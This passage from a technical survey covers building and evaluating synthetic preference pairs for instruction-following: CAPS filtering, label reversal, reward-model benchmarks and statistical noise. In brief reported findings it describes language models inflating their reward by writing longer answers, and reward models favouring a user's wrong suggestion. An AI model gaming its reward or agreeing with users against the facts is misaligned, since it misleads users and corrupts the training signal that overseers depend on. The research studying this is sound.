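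5. A ratio decides which pairs of responses to keep, and the model trains on them with ordinary DPO. The criterion itself doesn't appear in the training data.

Both judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. Each scores a response three times, and CAPS uses the median.

The test in step 4 splits the responses by their criterion score. Those above 7 count as compliant, those below 7 as non-compliant, and CAPS leaves out the rest. It then compares the blind scores of the two groups using Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

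d = (mean blind score of compliant responses − mean blind score of the others) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose the criterion is that advice on repotting should explain drainage. Three responses that explain it receive blind scores of 7, 8 and 9, and three that leave it out receive 6, 7 and 8. The means are 8 and 7 and the pooled standard deviation is 1, so d is 1. CAPS keeps requests with d between 0.5 and 2, so this one passes. A criterion about the colour of the pot would probably have a d near 0. A very high d suggests either a trivial difference, such as an answer in the wrong language, or scores that barely vary within each group.

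The judge scores responses without seeing the criterion, because a judge that had read it would give compliant responses higher marks and make the result circular. But with so few responses, d is noisy. If a criterion made no difference and each group had ten responses with normally distributed scores, d would still exceed 0.5 about 14% of the time.

The test also says nothing about individual pairs, so CAPS computes two gaps for each. Δ_A is the difference between the two responses' criterion scores, and Δ_B is the difference between their blind scores. The attribution ratio is

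AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

and a pair needs a ratio of at least 0.6:

| Criterion gap Δ_A | Blind gap Δ_B | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Keep |
| 2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | Discard |
| 4 | 1 | 4/4 = 1 | Keep |

In the pair with gaps of 2 and 5, the chosen response is much better overall but only slightly better on the criterion, so most of its advantage probably comes from something else.

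The threshold removes fewer pairs than one might expect. Scores are whole numbers, so a compliant response scores at least 8 and a non-compliant one at most 6, which makes Δ_A at least 2. Another rule keeps Δ_B between 1 and 5. Within these limits, the ratio is below 0.6 only when the gaps (Δ_A, Δ_B) are (2, 4) or (2, 5), and it is exactly 0.6 for (3, 5). The ranking of the remaining pairs may matter more. CAPS ranks them by AR × Δ_B, which equals the smaller of the two gaps, so pairs in which both gaps are large rank highest.

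A high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion caused the difference in quality. The gaps of 4 and 1 come from an example in the paper, where the criterion asks for several varied ways to rephrase a sentence. The chosen response has about twice as many phrases as the rejected one, so a model could learn from this pair that longer lists are better. The request also asks for "a full set of options", so the blind judge in effect saw much of the criterion.

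### Results for CAPS

For the main test, a program extracted criteria from HelpSteer3, a set of 35,000 human-labelled pairs, and CAPS turned them into 20,000 synthetic pairs. The researchers then trained two open models on each dataset:

| Model and data | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no DPO | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| 35,000 human pairs | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
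| 20,000 CAPS pairs | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no DPO | 85.4 | 27.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| 35,000 human pairs | 85.0 | 34.7 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| 20,000 CAPS pairs | 87.4 | 38.3 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

Training on the synthetic pairs gave better results in every comparison, including both tests of open-ended answers, so there is no sign that better compliance lowered quality. However, every result comes from a single training run. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead on IFBench is only eight prompts out of 300, and another random seed might change it noticeably. The gain in creative writing is much less likely to be due to chance.

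The comparison also doesn't show that synthetic pairs can replace human ones, since the criteria came from the same 35,000 human pairs. In a smaller experiment with criteria from 5,000 human pairs, 3,000 CAPS pairs matched the 5,000 originals on IFBench. With 6,500 CAPS pairs, the score was 32.3, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 human pairs. Doubling the CAPS pairs to 13,000 didn't raise the score.

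The ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model compare ways of selecting pairs from the same responses. PLawBench is a test of Chinese legal practice:

| Selection | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random pairs | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Full CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| Without the ranking | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Also without the ratio | 31.3 | 46.7 |
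| Also without the effect-size test | 28.7 | 46.2 |

Using both judges worked better than using either alone. Removing the ranking, the ratio and the effect-size test from CAPS reduced the number of correct IFBench prompts from 105 to 86, but lowered the legal test score by less than two points. Training on random pairs made the legal model much worse than no training at all, so most of the benefit on the legal test must come from pairing compliant responses with non-compliant ones and from the other quality rules.

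CAPS uses responses from several models. In the experiments on mixed writers described earlier, this practice made DPO models less safe. The CAPS researchers expect the ratio to remove pairs that differ mainly in style, but it removes few combinations of gaps. None of their benchmarks is a dedicated safety test.

The method is also expensive for synthetic data. Its medical version needed about 900,000 responses and 5.4 million judge calls to produce roughly 2,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900. That is 80 to 95 cents per pair, compared with Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. Judging accounts for most of the cost, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks first.

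### When the compliant response is worse

CAPS also requires both gaps to be positive, so it discards a pair if the response that meets the criterion is worse overall. Label reversal produces such pairs, and LIFT and M-LIFT depend on them.

For the two houseplant answers, a judge given the 150-word limit might score the 120-word answer 10 and the 180-word answer 3, so Δ_A is 7. A judge given only "How do I repot a houseplant?" might score them 6 and 8, so Δ_B is −2. CAPS would discard the pair, while M-LIFT would train on it with the 120-word answer as the winner.

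A developer who uses this rule has to decide which prompt the blind judge reads. If the judge also sees the word limit, it may lower the long answer's score to 4, and the same pair then passes with a Δ_B of 2. The original prompt is the right choice for measuring semantic quality, and the full prompt for checking whether a user would agree with the label.

The pairs that CAPS keeps teach a model that meeting the criterion is part of a good answer, but not what to give up when the criterion conflicts with overall quality. A model can also rank all of these pairs correctly while ignoring the instruction, just by picking the better answer. Reversed pairs prevent this, but they teach the model to put the instruction first even when it shouldn't.

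The CAPS rule therefore suits standards such as citing sources, covering a topic fully or using a friendly tone. People who ask for sources want a better answer, so a pair in which the answer with sources gives worse advice is a poor example of what they meant. Reversed pairs suit hard limits, such as the web form's 150-word maximum.

For hard limits, a developer could replace the CAPS rule with a minimum score. The winner could be worse than the loser on the original prompt, but it would still have to score at least, say, 6 out of 10. This would keep the 120-word houseplant answer and remove the advice to feed grapes to a dog. The teacher's validation in Bidirectional Preference Synthesis has a similar purpose. None of these papers compares the same model trained with and without the reversed pairs that a minimum score would allow, so it is unknown how much they add to pairs like those in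 CAPS. CAPS raised IFBench by more than nine points without reversed pairs, so they aren't necessary for every gain in compliance.

### A human spot check

Model judges share blind spots, so people should look at a random sample before training starts. Each annotator should see the prompt and both responses in random order, without the label, the judges' scores or the names of the models that wrote them. It helps to ask two questions separately:

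- Given only the original prompt, which response is the better answer, and does either contain a serious error?
- Given the full prompt with its added instructions, which response would the user prefer?

Different annotators should answer the two questions, or the same annotators should answer the one about the original prompt first, because they can't forget an instruction once they have read it. The instructions for the two CAPS judges would work as annotation forms with little change. The blind judge's instructions, for example, cover relevance, correctness, helpfulness, completeness and coherence. Annotators needn't count words, since a program does that better. If a language model wrote the prompt, annotators should also say whether it reads like a real request, as in the audit of Bidirectional Preference Synthesis.

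A label counts as wrong if people prefer the other response under the full prompt. The number of pairs needed to estimate the share of wrong labels p to within e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004 ≈ 456.2, so 457 pairs. Other sample sizes give:

| Pairs checked | Margin of error at a 5% error rate |
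|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 457 | ±2.0 points |
| 1,825 | ±1.0 point |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the dataset unless the dataset is small. For 2,000 pairs, correcting for sampling without replacement reduces the required sample to 372.

Lin and colleagues use the same formula to show why nobody can measure people's preferences this precisely for every pair. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, it takes 97 annotations to estimate the split to within ten percentage points. That is too expensive to do for each of 20,000 pairs, although checking a few hundred pairs once is affordable.

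The formula assumes that the annotators are right. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and each annotator misjudges 10% of pairs. As with the error-prone model judge in the RMBoost example, a single annotator will disagree with 14% of the labels, nearly three times the true error rate. A majority vote of three annotators who make mistakes independently will disagree with 7.5%. Three votes on each of 457 pairs requires 1,371 judgements, and even then the developer should read the disputed pairs before concluding that the labels are wrong.

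An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a third of the 457 sampled pairs have reversed labels, that group has only about 152 pairs and a margin of error of ±3.5 points. Reversed pairs are the riskiest, so it makes sense to draw a full sample of 457 from them and a smaller one from the rest.

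## Testing whether the reward model still recognises good answers

Checking the pairs doesn't show what a model learns from them. A reward model trained on correctly labelled pairs can still become worse at recognising good answers if it misses the added instructions. The basic test for this has four steps:

1. Before augmenting anything, the developer sets aside some of the human-labelled pairs.
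2. The developer trains one reward model on the remaining pairs, and another on the same pairs plus the augmented ones. Both start from the same base model.
3. The developer counts how often each model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. The prompts contain no added instructions, so this accuracy measures semantic quality.
4. The developer repeats the count on examples that test added instructions.

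Splitting the data before augmenting it matters because augmentation reuses responses. If the developer augmented first, the 180-word houseplant answer could appear in the training data with a prompt that sets a word limit and in the test data with a prompt that doesn't. A model could then do well on the test by memorising the answer.

### Results on three models

Sun and colleagues ran this test with pairs from OpenAssistant, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. They compared ordinary training with M-LIFT, MuSC and their own method, MAPL, which compares prompts instead of reversing labels. For the instruction test, they made two prompt comparisons from each held-out pair, one for each response. The table shows accuracy in percent:

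| Training | Quality, Qwen2-1.5B | Quality, Qwen2-7B | Quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions, Qwen2-1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2-7B | Instructions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.56 | 61.94 | 62.22 | 64.17 | 68.75 | 63.75 |
| M-LIFT | 60.00 | 60.56 | 61.67 | 77.22 | 81.67 | 82.92 |
| MuSC | 55.28 | 61.39 | 60.28 | 69.03 | 72.50 | 75.28 |
| MAPL | 61.94 | 63.89 | 63.33 | 91.81 | 94.31 | 94.31 |

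M-LIFT improved accuracy on instructions by 13 to 19 points but lowered accuracy on quality by 0.6 to 1.4 points. MuSC also lowered accuracy on quality for all three models, including a drop of 5.28 points for the smallest. MAPL improved both scores for every model. These figures are the main evidence that older methods reduce semantic quality in reward models.

### What 360 pairs can show

Sun and colleagues give neither the number of test pairs nor any margin of error, so the calculations here are additions to their results. Every quality score in the table is a multiple of 1/360. For example, 61.94% is 223 out of 360, and 60.56% is 218. The test set therefore almost certainly contains 360 pairs. (The instruction scores are multiples of 1/720, which fits two comparisons per pair.)

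The standard error of a score of 61.94% on 360 pairs is

√(0.6194 × 0.3806 / 360) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, nearly twice M-LIFT's largest drop. But this overstates the uncertainty of a comparison, because both models judge the same pairs and usually agree. Only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. An exact paired test (McNemar's test) therefore looks at those pairs alone. If augmentation made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either model.

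The net changes from ordinary training, in pairs, are:

| Training | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-LIFT | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| MuSC | −19 | −2 | −7 |
| MAPL | +5 | +7 | +4 |

M-LIFT's net loss of five verdicts on the 7-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. The evidence against M-LIFT would be strongest if only five verdicts changed and all five got worse. The probability of five changes in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even then the loss wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. If 21 verdicts got worse and 16 got better, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.5. M-LIFT did worse on all three models, but three differences would have the same sign a quarter of the time by chance.

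MuSC's loss of 19 pairs, by contrast, is statistically significant at the 5% level unless more than about 80 of the 360 verdicts changed. MAPL's gains are as uncertain as M-LIFT's losses. Even the largest gap between the two methods, 12 pairs on the 7-billion-parameter model, has a p-value of about 0.07 if 36 verdicts differ.

A developer can work out in advance how many pairs a test needs. Let q be the share of verdicts that change and d the drop in accuracy to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the test needs about

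n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · q / d²

pairs. For M-LIFT's drop of 5/360, or 1.4 points, this gives:

| Share of verdicts that change | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 4,100 |
| 20% | 8,100 |

If 10% of verdicts change, a test on 360 held-out pairs, about a tenth of the dataset, would reliably detect a drop in accuracy of 4.7 points or more. A developer could instead test on all of the roughly 3,600 pairs by splitting them into ten parts and training ten times, with a different part held out for testing each time. With the same share of changed verdicts, this would detect a drop of about 1.5 points.

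A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that M-LIFT is harmless. With 10% of verdicts changing, the 95% interval for its effect on the 7-billion-parameter model runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9.

Errors in the human labels also make losses in accuracy look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a model that is right 74% of the time would score 0.74 × 0.75 + 0.26 × 0.25 = 62%. Each point of true accuracy it lost would lower its score by only half a point, so M-LIFT's measured drop of 1.4 points could mean a true drop of 2.8. Error rates this high are plausible because the top two responses to a prompt are often close in quality.

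### Is the comparison fair?

The instruction test favours MAPL because it consists of prompt comparisons, which MAPL trains on and M-LIFT doesn't, and uses the same kind of instruction-writing functions as MAPL. A model could also do well by learning which instructions are usually easy to meet. MAPL's lead of 11 to 15 points over M-LIFT may therefore be weak evidence that MAPL is better at picking the compliant response out of two, which is what a reward model has to do in RLHF.

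MuSC had a different disadvantage. It needs specially built prompts, so Sun and colleagues trained its reward model on MuSC's own dataset, whereas they trained and tested the other three on OpenAssistant pairs. MuSC's loss of 5.28 points may therefore come from the change of dataset rather than from the way MuSC builds its pairs. MuSC also weights individual tokens in the DPO loss, and a reward model has no equivalent because it scores the response as a whole.

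A reward model can score well on the quality test partly by preferring longer responses. On Cai and colleagues' similar test set, a rule that always picked the longer response would score about 60%, almost as much as the reward models in the table. If M-LIFT reduced a model's preference for long answers, its accuracy could therefore fall slightly even though it recognised good advice just as well. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would show whether this had happened, and needs no new data.

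### Choosing between responses to the same prompt

A better instruction test compares different responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in its benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts.

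| Category | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | an answer that stays on topic |
| Factuality | 475 | an answer without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | the right choice between helping and refusing |
| Mathematics | 183 | a correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | the answer that meets an added instruction |
| Ties | 102 | all the correct answers to an open question |

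Held-out accuracy averages over all the prompts in the dataset, so a gain in casual conversation could hide a loss in mathematics. RewardBench 2 reports the categories separately. Its ties category also tests how a reward model scores several right answers to the same question, which ordinary pairs can't do. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them all above the wrong ones without strongly preferring red to green.

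In the instruction category, a program checked that one response followed the added instruction and three did not. Malik and colleagues then checked by hand that following the instruction hadn't made the good response worse in other ways. These checks make the right answer clear, but they exclude the cases in dispute here, where the compliant response is the worse answer. An augmented reward model could do well in this category and still score compliant responses above better ones too often.

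Precise instructions are the hardest category for strong reward models. The best model overall in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instructions. The precise instructions category has 160 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for scores near 50%, so small gains from augmentation wouldn't be visible. The benchmark is still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* used it in June 2026 to test model judges, leaving out the ties.

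*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to the request. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in different styles, and then write a prompt for each response that it fits better than the other three do. For the task of defining armed robbery, a terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one fits a safety workshop for teenagers.

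This design removes both shortcuts described in the section on prompt comparisons. A model that ignores the prompt always ranks the four responses in the same order, so it picks the right one for exactly one prompt in four. A model that has only learned which prompts tend to win can't tell the four responses apart, because they share a prompt. Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best picked the fitting response 49.27% of the time. The requirements concern style, so a developer would need to build a similar test for word limits. Two responses and two prompts are enough for each case.

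### Separating substance from style

A reward model can pass a test by preferring long or well-formatted answers. To address this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one response is right and the other contains an error, often a small one. For one question about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong response differs from the right one by a single word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model gave the right response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong response scored 4.66.

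Each of the 1,327 test cases has three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons and three kinds of accuracy:

- Easy accuracy covers comparisons in which the right response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers those in which both have the same style.
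- Hard accuracy covers those in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

In October 2024, the model with the best average scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%, so it seems to have favoured plain, short answers. Researchers were still using the benchmark in January 2026, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

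For augmentation, the gap between easy and hard accuracy reveals changes that held-out accuracy does not. If training on length limits only weakens a model's preference for long answers, easy accuracy should fall, hard accuracy should rise, and normal accuracy should stay about the same. If the model becomes worse at recognising errors, normal accuracy should fall as well.

Liu and colleagues also used DPO models as reward models, scoring answers with the reward that DPO implies. On four datasets, DPO models had average accuracies 2 to 5 points higher than ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. Zhou and Li found the reverse with two Tulu 3 models. The reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore can't assume that a separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same strengths.

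### Rewording prompts and responses

A good answer stays good if someone paraphrases it or adds a typo. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes of this kind to an older benchmark, RewardBench. Some keep the meaning exactly, such as adding quotation marks around the text, while others keep it approximately, such as spelling mistakes and machine paraphrases. A third group is designed for particular subjects. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, for example, the final answer is always in a box in the right solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

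Held-out pairs can't reveal such a weakness if the training data contain the same pattern. Of seven ordinary reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of using paraphrases in training. The first simply adds each paraphrase ỹ as another example with the original response's quality score s. The second penalises differences between the scores of a response and its paraphrase:

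L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on the original benchmark and, after the slash, on the reworded version:

| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Penalty on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
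| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

Both methods lowered accuracy on the original benchmark in every category, and both raised accuracy on the reworded version in every category except safety. But when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each prompt, a model judge preferred the answers chosen by the model trained with the penalty. A reward model can therefore lose a few points on familiar test pairs and still choose better answers elsewhere, which is another reason not to give too much weight to M-LIFT's 1.4 points.

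*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to test another training method. For prompts with checkable instructions, a program should recheck the reworded responses.

### Biases that benchmarks miss

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. All five had several:

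- **Length:** An older model favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, did the opposite and sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a long correct one.
- **Hedging:** Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
- **Agreement with the user:** The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
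- **Position:** Scores depended on where the right answer stood in a list of options.
- **Familiar style:** Scores rose or fell slightly with how typical a response was of a particular language model.

The overcorrection for length is the most relevant to LIFT and M-LIFT, which also teach models that shorter answers can be better. A developer should therefore use prompts with no length limit to test whether the model favours longer or shorter answers.

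Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. For length, they subtracted the average internal vector of short correct solutions from that of long ones and scaled the difference to a unit vector, p. They then removed the component along p from h, the vector from which the reward model computes a score, leaving h − (p · h)p. In the older model, this lowered the correlation between response length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method didn't work for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

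Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This shows that the correction did little damage, but also that the benchmark is barely sensitive to these biases. An augmented reward model could acquire one of them and keep its score. Detecting this requires a targeted test, such as adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the good houseplant answer and checking whether the model now scores the poor one higher.

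### Does accuracy predict later results?

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A reward model's accuracy predicts fairly well how successful it will be at picking answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers on seven benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between these results and the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

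In theory, average accuracy could miss errors confined to the answers that the reward model scores highest. When it chooses from N = 64 answers, the chance that at least one falls in the top 1% of its scores is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%, so errors within that 1% could spoil nearly half of its choices while hardly affecting average accuracy. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that such failures were rare in practice and occurred only in programming tasks. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the paper's purpose-built statistic at predicting where a limit on N would help.

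*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) also supports using pairwise accuracy to compare reward models. Pairwise accuracy tracked the loss from choosing a wrong answer out of 32 more closely than two alternative measures did. But a reward model can be better than others and still choose answers poorly. In 30 of 70 tests, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picked the answer in the same position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight.

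Accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced language models of about the same quality. If accuracy on held-out pairs follows the same pattern, a loss of one or two points from augmentation might make no visible difference to the trained language model.

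How well the reward model matched the language model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from the language model, or had started from a different fine-tuned version of the same Llama base model. In the second case, even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the language model. So a developer should compare ordinary and augmented training using reward models that start from the same fine-tuned version as the language model.

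Other studies agree that the link is weak:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.
- Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. They had only four reward models, and neither figure reaches the 5% level.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, lengths stayed much more stable.
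- In *R-Align* (2026), two model judges had similar benchmark accuracy. One steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter language model, while the other made its performance collapse even as its rewards kept rising.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. The best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning.

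In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They attribute this to accuracy counting every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the language model's current average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Suppose a reward model gives the better of two answers to a houseplant question 1.0 and the worse one 1.2, while the language model's own answers average 2.0. The ranking is wrong, but training makes both answers less likely, so the mistake hardly matters.

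They therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the worse answer scores at least as high as the average. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still weak. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement, so these figures also depend on that model's biases.

Shang and colleagues show that even a correct ranking can hold back training on prompts with several instructions. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two added instructions, giving either half a point for each instruction met or one point only for meeting both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. In some cases, though, partial credit worked better. A reward model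 that correctly ranks a half-compliant answer above a non-compliant one would pass every accuracy test in this section, but could still leave the language model following only the easier instruction.

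## Testing the trained language model's answers

A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how well a language model trained with it will answer, and DPO has no separate reward model to test. Developers therefore also have to test the language model's answers.

A trained model's answers need at least two kinds of test. A program can check that a repotting guide has fewer than 150 words, but not whether its advice would kill the plant. A model judge can assess the advice but is less reliable at checking whether the answer follows instructions. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges rank answers by instruction-following, Gemini 3 Pro's rankings correlated at 0.609 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.755 for people. *ComplexIF* recommends using programs to check format and model judges to check open-ended requirements. It also advises using the judges' scores to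 rank models, not as absolute measures.

Among the common tests, IFEval and IFBench use programs to measure compliance with instructions. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 use language models to judge answer quality, with MT-Bench giving scores from 1 to 10 and AlpacaEval 2 reporting win rates.

Compliance and quality can rise together, as they did with Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis, but it takes one test of each kind to see it.

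### Conflicting results for LIFT and M-LIFT

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports "no performance degradation" from LIFT on AlpacaEval 2. These are the win rates on ordinary prompts, without added limits:

| Model | Raw, ordinary DPO | Raw, LIFT | Length-controlled, ordinary DPO | Length-controlled, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 8.6 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 12.6 | 12.9 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
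| Llama-3-8B, base | 7.8 | 7.2 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.8 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 26.5 |

At least one of the two scores rose for every model, and the paper's discussion emphasizes the score that rose. For an 8-billion-parameter model whose raw score fell, it cites the length-controlled score. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, it gives only the raw score, which rose by 0.3 points. The 2.8-point fall in that model's length-controlled score is in an appendix table. Averaged over the four models, the raw score fell by 0.5 points and the length-controlled score rose by 0.4, so there is no clear change overall.

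The largest drop, from 25.8 to 22.7, corresponds to about 25 of the 805 prompts. If LIFT changed the judge's verdict on a fifth of the prompts, a drop of this size would be of borderline statistical significance.

Sun and colleagues found that M-LIFT lowered MT-Bench scores, while their own method, MAPL, hardly changed them. Yuan and colleagues also ran MT-Bench on their LIFT models, which allows a more direct comparison:

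| Model | Ordinary DPO | LIFT | M-LIFT | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 7.45 | 7.54 | | |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 7.58 | 7.45 | | |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 7.11 | 6.99 | | |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.38 | 8.32 | | |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7.26 | | 6.99 | 7.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.73 | | 7.45 | 7.75 |

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. LIFT lowered the scores of three of four models by 0.06 to 0.13, and M-LIFT lowered both of its scores by at least about twice as much. Sun and colleagues report no MT-Bench results for MuSC or for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. MuSC used with that model lost the most in their reward-model test.

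LIFT's averages also conceal a pattern. Yuan and colleagues split the MT-Bench scores into two groups of categories (ordinary DPO first, then LIFT):

| Model | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | The other five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 5.30 → 4.77 | 8.74 → 9.21 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 5.03 → 4.70 | 9.10 → 9.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4.90 → 4.40 | 8.44 → 8.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.30 → 6.27 | 9.62 → 9.55 |

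(The paper prints the two columns in the opposite order for Llama-3-8B, but only the order used here gives the right overall score.) All four models got worse at mathematics, coding and reasoning. By chance alone, all four scores would move in the same direction one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence. Shorter working can't fully explain the losses, because the first model had one of the largest even though its average answer grew from 189 to 275 words.

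### What differs between the two studies

LIFT and M-LIFT both took their original pairs from OpenAssistant, but M-LIFT adds several instructions at once and reverses a larger share of the labels. The LIFT team trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the M-LIFT team trained models with up to 8 billion. The teams also chose when to stop training in different ways.

The length of training may matter as much as the pairs. Sun and colleagues trained in batches of eight, so five passes took about 2,000 steps for ordinary DPO and about 6,100 for M-LIFT, which has three times as many pairs. More DPO training can lower scores by itself. In the experiments with Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, ordinary DPO scored lower on IFBench at step 100 than at step 60, so some of M-LIFT's drop in scores could come from the extra steps. MAPL is evidence against this explanation because it makes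 even more comparisons per original pair and its scores fell by almost nothing. However, its loss functions also work differently.

Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and after each pass over the data, and tested each one on validation prompts with and without length limits. They stopped training when the average win rate fell. This procedure would tend to reject a model whose ordinary answers had become clearly worse, whatever the training pairs contained. Sun and colleagues do not describe selecting checkpoints this way.

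### The noise in 80 questions

MT-Bench is small enough for chance to produce differences like these. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured the noise by having five models answer every question ten times and five judges score every answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the closest of the five to Sun and colleagues' models, they split the variance of a single score into parts:

- 1.530 from differences between questions
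- 0.266 from differences between repeated answers to the same question
- 1.486 from leftover variation in the judges' scores, apart from each judge's general strictness

With one answer per question and one judge, the standard error of the average is

√((1.530 + 0.266 + 1.486) / 80) ≈ 0.20

(The paper's own table labels ranges of about this size as 95% confidence intervals, but they match one standard error.)

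Two versions of a model answer the same questions, so the differences between questions largely cancel when a developer compares them. The other two parts count twice, once for each version:

√(2 × (0.266 + 1.486) / 80) ≈ 0.21

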